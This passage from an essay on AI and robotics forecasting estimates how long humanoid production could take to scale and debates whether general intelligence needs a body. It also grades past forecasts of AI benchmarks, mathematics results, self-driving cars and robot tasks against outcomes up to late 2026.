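$$\log_2\left(\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}\right) = \log_2(1{,}000) \approx 10 \text{ years}$$

Going from a million humanoid robots to a billion would take ten years if the number doubled every year, five if it doubled every six months, and twenty if it doubled every two years. In the last year of the ten-year case, factories would have to make about 500 million robots, more than five times the number of cars the world makes now. The world still has far fewer than a million humanoids. Recent shipment estimates add up to about 60,000, so reaching the first million would take another four doublings.

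The first artificial person could arrive without any of this growth. A laboratory would need to build only one, so it doesn't matter how many reducers the world makes or how long a factory takes to build. The price hardly matters either. Cotra wondered whether anyone could make a great robot hand for $100 million. The answer may be decisive for a single artificial person, though it is of little use for mass production. A team could also replace worn parts every night, provided it could do so unnoticed.

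Such a project would still need convincing skin, a long-lasting power supply and months of trials. Someone would also have to want to do it, and most robot makers don't. Binder doesn't expect robots to look like people, because machines that no longer have to use human tools can take better shapes. Most of the workers in the automated economy he describes are robot arms, cranes and self-driving excavators. But if AGI made engineering very cheap, a film studio or a rich enthusiast might be able to afford a project that makes no sense as an investment.

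### Decades to change an economy

In August 2026 Brooks argued that people make bad predictions because they confuse four time scales. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can grow in months. A well-engineered software product takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, and hardware takes longer. A technology needs more than 50 years of continuous use at scale to reshape the world economy, as electricity and shipping containers did.

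Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich in 1987. He rode in one of Google's in 2012. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, is now licensed to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks says his own research was also slow to reach practical use. He contributed 40 years ago to a field now central to drones and farm robots, and that contribution took 30 years to start becoming practical.

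A reader asked Brooks whether AI was shortening these cycles, perhaps to ten years. He answered that this was the "this time is different mistake", and that people had made it about all his other examples too. He is right about that, but human engineers did the work in all those cases, so the examples can't show what would happen if a company could run a million artificial engineers.

Binder answers that AGI would spread less like a new machine than like a wave of skilled workers looking for jobs. He adds that businesses and consumers took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. That is weak evidence about robots, because people can use a chatbot on a phone they already own, while somebody has to build and deliver every robot. Brooks's history is the better guide to mass use until AGI actually shortens a hardware cycle.

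For the first artificial person, the relevant period is the 10 to 20 years from idea to laboratory demonstration, because his 50 years start only once a technology is in use at scale. Getting to a demonstration is mostly research, where AGI would help most.

### Capable humanoids before AGI

Capable robots could also come before AGI. Nathan Metzger, a professional forecaster quoted by Metaculus, thinks it nearly inevitable that several companies will sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Even Brooks predicts that dexterous robot hands will be generally available between 2030 and 2040, although he marks the later date "I hope!" The LEAP experts' overall median for AGI is in the late 2050s, so if they and Brooks are both right, dexterous robot hands will be available well before AGI.

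The lag between AGI and artificial people depends on when AGI arrives. If it comes in 2028, nearly all the work on hands, skin and batteries will remain to be done. If it comes in 2058, engineers will have had thirty more years, and an artificial person might follow within months. This is a good reason not to forecast artificial people by adding a fixed number of years to an AGI date.

Robots that look more or less human are already for sale. In June 2026 the Chinese company UBTech launched the U1, a full-size humanoid designed to look very lifelike, priced from 119,800 yuan (roughly $17,000). According to TMTPost's *订单排到2027年，谁在支撑人形机器人的“量产元年”？*, the audience was much less enthusiastic about the robot than about its trailer, and one internet user dismissed it as an expensive chat partner.

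A full artificial person could come before AGI, depending on how AGI is defined. Under the LEAP panel's definition, AGI has to master every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas an artificial person needs only the mind of one ordinary adult. An artificial person is much less likely to come first under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is based on a single well-educated adult.

### Does general intelligence need a body?

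Some researchers think AGI can't come first because intelligence depends on having a body. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesises that a body is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. All the agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and human abilities evolved from those of animals that had to move and survive. The paper suggests that language models may only simulate general intelligence. In 1991, Brooks similarly criticised attempts to build intelligence from symbolic reasoning without sensors and motors to connect it to the world.

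The fact that every known intelligent creature has a body is weak evidence that AGI will need one. Every such creature has also needed food, and nobody concludes that AGI will have to eat. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) finds good evidence that people's concepts grew out of seeing, moving and touching, but concludes that the evidence doesn't establish that general intelligence requires a body. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) similarly argues that understanding human intelligence requires taking the body into account, but that intelligence in general shouldn't be tied to one kind of body.

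*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) argues that an intelligent system's symbols must be connected to what they stand for, so that "hot" is more than a word that often appears near "stove". In its view, a body is one way to provide this connection, called grounding, but not the only way. Other researchers think a simulated body in a simulated world would be enough. The philosopher David Chalmers goes further in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), defending the possibility of "pure thinkers", beings that can think without any senses.

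Definitions of AGI based on mental work avoid much of this dispute because they judge a system by what it can do, not by how it came to understand. If a body is necessary, systems without one will keep failing some tests of mental work. AGI would then arrive later than most forecasters expect, but artificial people would follow sooner after it, because much of the work on bodies would already be done. The body wouldn't have to be human, though; *NeuroAI and Beyond* counts the octopus among its examples of intelligent animals.

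## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve, especially in mathematics. Many older predictions of human-level AI were too early, with dates that had already passed by 2012. But those predictions were about general intelligence, while nearly all the recent forecasts that can be scored are about narrow gains, such as a score on a mathematics test. No forecast of AGI has resolved under strict criteria, so a good record of forecasting test scores is only indirect evidence about AGI dates.

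### Predictions made before 2012

Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by 2000 machines would pass his test 30% of the time. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with human-level mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

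Predicted dates were often fifty years apart. But 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. This gave some support to the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Predicting it in twenty years is convenient because it makes the work sound important and few people will check the date while the predictor is still working. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

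They also argued that nobody should expect experts to be good at predicting when AGI will arrive. People learn to judge well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Experts may make predictions about AGI only a few times in a career and never find out whether they were right.

The study's conclusion that experts' predictions looked just like other people's came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the column used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, so some people, including Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation and still found a tendency to predict dates 10 to 25 years ahead. It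 was strongest among AGI researchers (54% of their predictions) and futurists (47%), and weaker among other AI researchers (27%) and everyone else (13%).

The data were also thin. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with only 65 predictions. In it, people who volunteered a prediction in public expected human-level AI roughly ten years sooner than similar people who answered surveys. Only six of the predictions were made before 1980. All six were too early, but they may not have been typical. The computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people in the early 1970s, and most of them correctly expected no human-level AI before 2014.

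Forecasters no longer keep placing AGI about the same number of years away. The median date in Armstrong and Sotala's data was 2030, about 18 years after they published. If the expected wait had stayed the same, forecasters would now be predicting 2044. Instead, it has shrunk. In October 2022, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040, about 17 years away. By November 2026, it was April 2030, less than three and a half years away.

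### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was the first large test of how well experts and superforecasters could predict AI progress. Over four months in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked partly in teams and could win prizes for good written arguments. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

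By September 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the first accuracy results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the questions were about AI test results, and AI did better than the forecasters expected on all four.

| Test | What AI had to do | Probability experts gave the actual result | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
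| MATH | Solve school competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Reach gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An event with an 8.6% chance happens about one time in twelve, so a single result like that wouldn't prove much, but four surprises in the same direction are harder to explain as bad luck.

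The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters predicted. So the forecasters weren't simply cautious about new technology, and applying a rule such as "experts always underestimate change" would have made their climate forecasts worse.

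Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

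### Test scores and revenue since 2025

In October 2026 Todd compared about 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. These included his own forecasts for the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competition programming problems.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
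|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average of every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | By the end of 2026, 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) or 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
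| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The time-horizon forecasts went out of date fastest. The best published time horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April, and it doubled before the survey closed. Todd had predicted about 6 hours by the end of the year.

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, unlike the experts, superforecasters and public. Todd suggests that when leaders promised something within six months, expecting it in 6 to 18 months would have worked well.

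AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher about the leaders than Todd is. By September, it had settled five forecasts and counted four as misses. The misses included Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The verdicts differ partly because the site treats a forecast that comes true a few months late the same as one that never comes true, while Todd considers how late it was. The site also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

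*2025 in AI predictions* has a similar problem. It reviews notable predictions about 2025 and finds that most overestimated AI progress, but its author points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect something impressive. The finding that forecasters underestimated AI progress therefore applies to panels and surveys, where people answer questions someone else has chosen, but not to notable predictions.

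### A group that was nearly right

Some forecasters did anticipate the progress of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, whom the organisers recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and very bullish, with half expecting HLMI by 2030.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened, or soon after | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
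|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |

Their forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, but they overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified. They had advantages over the tournament's forecasters because they were predicting only one year ahead and had already seen OpenAI's o3, which had sharply raised several of these scores. A group that tends to expect fast progress will also look skilful in any year when progress is fast, so one year of accurate forecasts doesn't show that the group is skilled.

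Even this group badly underestimated revenue. Its median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. One reason is that the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already several months old. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, and revenue grew to 4.8 times that. But many respondents expected revenue only to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct figure.

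Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421. She published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, but by February she thought those for software engineering were much too conservative, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). When she scored the forecasts again in *hurtling through 2026*, the results were mixed. Her list of possible achievements in mathematics began with solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, and in July several AI systems got full marks on the whole paper. But no AI had met her most ambitious target for games, which was to turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as one of her favourites.

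### The mathematics forecasts

The largest known error is AI researchers' median of about 2054, from December 2024, for AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank. OpenAI's solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, came 21 months later. A median isn't a promise that nothing will happen earlier, so it's worth working out how surprising this was. If the chance were the same every year, a median 29 years away would imply a probability within 21 months (1.75 years) of

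$$1 - 2^{-1.75/29} \approx 4\%$$

Todd gave such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

In October OpenAI released the 372 papers discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), and in November the Riemann hypothesis was resolved. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said it was time to panic if AI solved a Millennium Problem. He objects to people who now treat such a solution as unremarkable and say the time to panic is when AI reaches some later achievement.

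Researchers' earlier forecasts had looked much better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited the 32 milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey in 2023 and judged the overall forecast "just right". But this verdict can hide large errors that cancel out, because researchers can be right about the average speed of progress and still be wrong about which abilities come first. By 2023 AI was writing school essays but had not yet mastered laundry or the video game *Angry Birds*.

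### AI 2027 and the State of AI Report

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, made enough specific predictions for its authors to measure reality against it. In Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, they estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace during 2025. At that pace, something the scenario shows happening after 12 months would take

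$$\frac{12}{0.65} \approx 18.5 \text{ months}$$

The result depends on the averaging method. Giving each category of prediction equal weight, which the authors prefer, produces a figure between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that later data raised their estimate to about 75% in July, and then to between 70% and 90% in August.

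Some of the predictions in AI 2027 were too high and others too low. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. By September 2026, Anthropic's was around $65 billion, compared with the $38 billion predicted for the scenario's largest company. The estimated speed-up of software research from AI was lower than predicted, mainly because the forecasters decided they had overestimated the speed-up at the start.

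Forecasts are harder to grade when the tests change. *AI 2027* predicted a score on OSWorld for August 2025, but the makers of OSWorld had replaced the test with a corrected version, on which some models scored higher and others lower. *Checking in on AI-2027* treats the two versions as comparable and finds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within three percentage points of the predicted score, a month late.

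By these measures *AI 2027* is one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, although its authors did most of the grading themselves. They have described the next year or two well, but their later dates moved by years within three months. In August 2026 Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could replace a leading company's human programmers was January 2030. By November he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder target, during 2027.

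Going by the State of AI Report's own tally, 48% of its predictions since 2018 have come true, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The predictions don't come with probabilities, so it's hard to know whether this is good. A 48% hit rate would be excellent for long shots but poor for near certainties.

### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Todd gives two reasons for his own early mistakes. The first is that AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it underestimates progress if the new trend continues. He also gave too little weight to the possibility of a further speedup.

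The LEAP experts' time-horizon forecast seems to contain a similar error. To get from 1.5 hours on 20 April to their median of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, the horizon would have to double every

$$\frac{255 \text{ days}}{\log_2(3.4/1.5)} \approx 216 \text{ days}$$

That is slower than even METR's long-run average doubling time of 197 days for the 50% horizon, and much slower than the 131 days METR had measured since 2023. At 131 days per doubling, the forecast would have been 5.8 hours, close to Todd's.

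Todd's other mistake was to read scores as if they rose in a straight line. On a steady logarithmic trend, he points out, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A score can't keep doubling once it gets near 100%, so for the whole range it's better to use the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a model scores 2% on a new test and its odds of a correct answer double every two months (both figures are invented). Its score reaches 14% after six months, 57% after a year and 91% after 18 months. Someone who extends the first six months in a straight line will expect 26% after a year and 38% after 18 months. To them, AI progress will seem to have sped up, even though the odds kept doubling at the same rate.

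Todd also expected new discoveries to come well after high test scores. FrontierMath problems have known answers, and he thought finding an answer nobody knew might be a much bigger step. Armstrong and Sotala drew a related distinction in 2012 between "grind", progress that comes from work and money, and "insight", which needs a new idea. They thought people could predict grind fairly well and insight hardly at all, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem nobody could predict the solution date of. They were right that mathematicians couldn't predict it. But once AI could generate and check huge numbers of ideas, some insights could come from grind, in the form of more computing power and better training.

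Some of Epoch AI's respondents set their Cybench forecasts too low because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking. They may have misjudged what companies would report rather than what AI could do.

### What forecasters got right

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This was a success, because some people who expected rapid progress also expected economic upheaval. But it was an easier forecast than most, because simply predicting no change would also have been right. That approach also did well in the tournament.

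Epoch AI's respondents overestimated how worried the public would become about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. Some had expected job losses to cause alarm.

AI's abilities can grow much faster than its effects. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 papers, though he expects some uses to emerge if mathematicians come to understand the new ideas. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become more impressive as fast as people who expect AGI early predict, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it late predict. The revenue figures count against his claim about usefulness, since customers have paid for AI sooner than either group expected.

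### From test scores to AGI dates

Adjusting the forecast wait for AGI in proportion to a past forecasting error is no better than guessing, because the result depends on which error is used. AI solved a famous mathematics problem in about one-seventeenth of the time researchers expected. Dividing the LEAP experts' 24-year wait for AGI by 17 would bring their date forward from 2050 to late 2027. But forecasters expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, so a correction based on that test would make the date later than 2050.

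The scored questions also contain less evidence than their number suggests. In the 2022 tournament the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results. If the four were independent, the experts would have given the whole set of results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did:

$$\frac{21.4}{9.3} \times \frac{25}{7.2} \times \frac{43.5}{20.1} \times \frac{8.6}{2.3} \approx 65$$

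But the four results weren't independent, because better language models raised all four scores. Anyone who failed to foresee that improvement would have been wrong about all four. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3.

Accuracy in forecasting benchmark results also hasn't shown whose long-range views to trust. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later scored about equally well on the 2025 questions. People who expect AGI later don't necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks. Some, like Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expect AGI to take decades because they think benchmarks poorly measure what AI still lacks. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy in the tournament and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100.

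It is unclear which AGI forecast to score. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and a 75% chance by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, when it was defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. They also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 but a 3% chance by 2100, which is inconsistent because the chance by the later date can't be lower.

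The test results matter for people whose AGI dates depend on a particular obstacle. Some teams in the tournament argued that AGI would come late because AI generalised badly, or because progress might need breakthroughs that more computing power couldn't supply. The discoveries of 2026 weaken those arguments considerably. They do much less to weaken arguments for late dates based on work that nobody can check quickly or work that requires a body.

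The next scheduled test of AGI forecasts may not be very informative. The tournament asked whether Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and AI specialists, only five of whom answered, gave it 9%. If he does, the specialists will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the two groups gave 99% and 91% to the chance that he doesn't, which are too close to show which group understood AGI better if that happens.

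## How accurate have forecasts about robots been?

Most robot forecasts whose dates have passed were too early. On one list of 20 predictions that executives made about self-driving cars, all 18 whose dates had passed by the end of 2025 were wrong. AI researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots are still much slower. However, in 2026 a humanoid ran faster than the best human runners, about two years before the same researchers expected it. Few robot forecasts have both a date and wording clear enough to judge, so any general pattern is based on a few cases.

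### One household in ten

In December 2015 the market research firm Juniper Research forecast that more than one in ten American households would own a consumer robot by 2020, up from fewer than one in 25 (Siegel, 2015, *Robots to reside in more than 1 in 10 American households*).

The forecast probably counted simple machines such as robot vacuum cleaners as robots, because in 2015 nothing else could have been in close to one household in 25, or about 5 million homes. On that definition, the forecast of one in ten households, or roughly 13 million, was probably about right. A single company that Rodney Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes worldwide. If "robot" meant a machine that could do several chores, the correct figure for 2020 was close to zero.

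Brooks quotes the head of a humanoid company who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, a forecast that can't be judged yet. The percentage is almost the same as in Juniper's forecast and the period is also five years, but a humanoid would be much harder to build.

### Makers' targets

In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla planned to build about 10,000 Optimus humanoids that year, and that he was confident it would build several thousand. A year later he told them that Optimus was still in research and development and wasn't doing significant work in Tesla's factories.

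Chinese makers did better. AgiBot aimed to make up to 5,000 robots in 2025. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's finding that AgiBot and its rival Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 that year. So output targets aren't always too optimistic. They are also easier to meet than promises of useful work, since one founder estimates that customers bought most of the humanoids installed in 2025 for entertainment.

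The company behind Jibo, a talking tabletop robot sold as a family companion, took orders in 2014 for delivery in late 2015. It did not ship the robot until 2017 and had collapsed by 2019.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest thing to a completed case, because companies set dates, spent billions and eventually put cars on the road. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that senior executives made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, some seven years earlier. By his assessment, none of those 18 came true on time or has come true since.

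Musk continued to set dates. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In October 2025 he promised 500 in Austin by the end of that year, but in November he said the fleet there would only double, to about 60 cars. He also wanted the service to be in six more cities by the end of December, but Brooks found it in none of them.

Waymo kept a more modest promise to add two American cities in 2025, which brought its total to five. But its cars still need help from remote staff, who advise them when they get stuck, and from gig workers, who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. They sent so many requests for human confirmation at once that replies were delayed, and stationary cars blocked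 junctions.

The AI researchers who answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey were more cautious than the executives. They expected machines to outdo human truck drivers by 2027, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). That date may also prove too early, but it was at least six years later than many of the executives' dates.

The executives were right that the technology would work but wrong about how long it would take to handle rare situations. A household robot will meet many of them too, but it has an advantage over a car because it can usually stop and wait without blocking a junction.

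### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel on 1 January 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He gave most of them one of three labels. NET 2028 means no earlier than 2028, BY 2028 means by that year, and NIML means "not in my lifetime", or not before 2050. As the dates pass, he marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

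This system makes it easy for a sceptic to score well. Of the 18 predictions in his table on cars, 15 are NET and three are NIML, and only one also has a BY date. A NET prediction counts as accurate whether the event happens in the stated year, fifty years later or never. His good record is therefore evidence that sceptics were right to doubt the early dates, but it is much weaker evidence of when anything will arrive.

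Brooks thinks he has been slightly too optimistic overall. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027, and some readers called him a pessimist. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

In his latest edition, from July 2026, he marked seven more predictions, some of them 18 months early. Two were about robots. In 2018 he had predicted that no robot would carry parcels from a van to inside a customer's front door before 2028, but that a laboratory might demonstrate this from 2025. He has still seen no convincing demonstration. He had also predicted that no robot would help old people with several physical tasks before 2028. Nineteen predictions remain open, none dated before 2030. Marking robot predictions early is a little risky, given how fast robots' test scores rose in autumn 2026, but a product that homes can rely on by the end of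 2027 looks very unlikely.

His most clearly pessimistic forecast was that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them anywhere within part of a major American city before 2032. By the start of 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't fully concede the point, because people help the cars remotely and the drop-off points aren't truly arbitrary. The first objection is weak, since he had specified a taxi without a driver and Waymo's taxis have none. The second is better, because his wording required arbitrary locations and a Waymo recently left him somewhere other than his house.

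He also underestimated language models. He had correctly predicted that AI's "next big thing" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, but he was unimpressed when it did. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) quotes him as saying that the models' "novelty will wear off" as people try to build real systems with them. Customers have since spent more on the models, and sooner, than most forecasters expected.

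Brooks also didn't foresee how quickly launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 would increase. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions, and 582 times eight years later. He calls that a very high growth rate for any complex technology.

### Laundry, LEGO and a road race

The AI Impacts surveys are a fairer test than executives' promises, because most of the researchers surveyed had nothing to sell and AI Impacts chose the questions. Three of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey were physical, and AI Impacts asked about them again in its 2022 survey.

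| Task | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2022 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 2022 | 2027 | Good results on simple items, but much too slow |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, using general-purpose robot hardware | 2024 | 2027 | No robot has shown this |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2028 | 2032 | A robot ran faster than the record pace in April 2026 |

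The writer Scott Alexander reviewed the first two surveys for Asterisk in 2023. He found that the 2016 researchers had given dates that were too early for six tasks and too late for six. The only physical task already due was laundry, which he marked as missed. He summarised the answers differently from the survey and got 2026 for both LEGO and the race. By his method, the researchers were within a year of the correct date for the race.

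Alexander also noticed that the forecast dates moved later between 2016 and 2022. The date for laundry slipped by five and a half years and the date for the race by six, so the race was still ten years away. He suspects that many people answer with a number of years that sounds about right for a hard problem, whatever year it is. The researchers had seemed good at forecasting in 2016 partly because "about six years" happened to be correct for several tasks. When they gave similar answers in 2022, their dates were too late for nine tasks that AI had already done or was about to do.

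Laundry folding is still the clearest miss. Alexander summarized the task as folding "as well as the best humans", which sets a higher standard for quality than the survey did but leaves out speed. Robots fail on speed. The DYNA Robotics machine that folded napkins for 24 hours took about 100 seconds for each, while a shop assistant needs only a few seconds.

It's hard to argue that any laboratory could have done the folding task by 2022. The researchers might defend their forecast by pointing out that Grace and colleagues asked what a leading laboratory could do, not what one had done. A laboratory that cared only about folding speed might manage the task now, and outsiders couldn't know.

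*LEGO* also looks like a miss by the survey's own date. Epoch AI's 2026 grades don't include it, but they list the precise insertion of small objects among the tasks that robots can do only under severe constraints in the laboratory. "Any LEGO set" includes sets with thousands of pieces, some smaller than a fingernail. In a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the typical answer was a 50% chance that robots would assemble IKEA furniture within five and a half years, or by about 2025. By 2026 they had done only parts of the job. Few people answered each question in that survey, so this is weaker evidence than the laundry date.

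By contrast, humanoid robots improved very quickly at *running*. Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoids in April 2025. Only 6 of the 21 robots finished, and the winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). A year later, more than 100 robots took part, and Lightning, a humanoid made by the Chinese phone company Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record of about 57 minutes.

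At Lightning's average speed, 5 km would take

$$50.43 \times \frac{5}{21.1} \approx 12.0 \text{ minutes}$$

The fastest 5 km run by a person took about 12 and a half minutes. Nobody has held the exact race the survey describes, but a robot that can keep up this pace for 21 km could presumably keep it up for 5 km. The 2016 date was therefore about two years too late, and the 2022 date about six.

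### A fast robot that can't deliver a parcel

Lightning navigated the course by itself, but Particle.news' *Honor’s ‘Lightning’ Robot Runs Half Marathon in 50:26, Beating the Human Record* reports that the organisers had mapped the route in advance and that support crews followed the robots. Near the finish Lightning hit a barricade, and its handlers had to stand it up again. About 60% of the robots in the race were remote-controlled, including another Honor machine that finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds but lost under the scoring rules.

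Honor had built Lightning to run. Its legs are 95 centimetres long, it has a liquid-cooling system, and Caixin Global (2026) reports that the team ran 40,000 tests over 3,000 kilometres. None of this would help it carry a parcel up a dark staircase. An Honor engineer discussing possible uses for the technology mentioned the cooling system and the structural reliability but not the running.

Still, Lightning essentially meets the survey's wording, which requires only that a two-legged robot win a race. The robot doesn't have to get up after a fall or cope with an unmapped street, and each of these abilities could take years to add. Forecasts about household tasks are similarly narrow. A robot that folds shirts at human speed on a workbench would meet the laundry forecast, even if somebody had to bring it the shirts, spread them out and put them away. A robot that does the laundry without that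 help could come years later.

Forecasters who want to know when robots will be usable can add the missing conditions to the question, such as a home the developers haven't seen, a month without remote help and a maximum number of breakages. The forecast dates would be later, and the conditions would be much harder to meet with a staged demonstration.

### Are robot dates too early and AI dates too late?

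The record seems to show that robot forecasts have mostly been too early, while forecasts of AI's mental abilities since 2022 have mostly been too late, above all in mathematics. The best evidence that this difference is real comes from the 2016 AI Impacts survey, because the same researchers were asked both kinds of question in the same way. They expected robots to fold laundry in under six years and AI to prove publishable new theorems in about 43. AI was proving new theorems within ten years, but robots still can't fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant.

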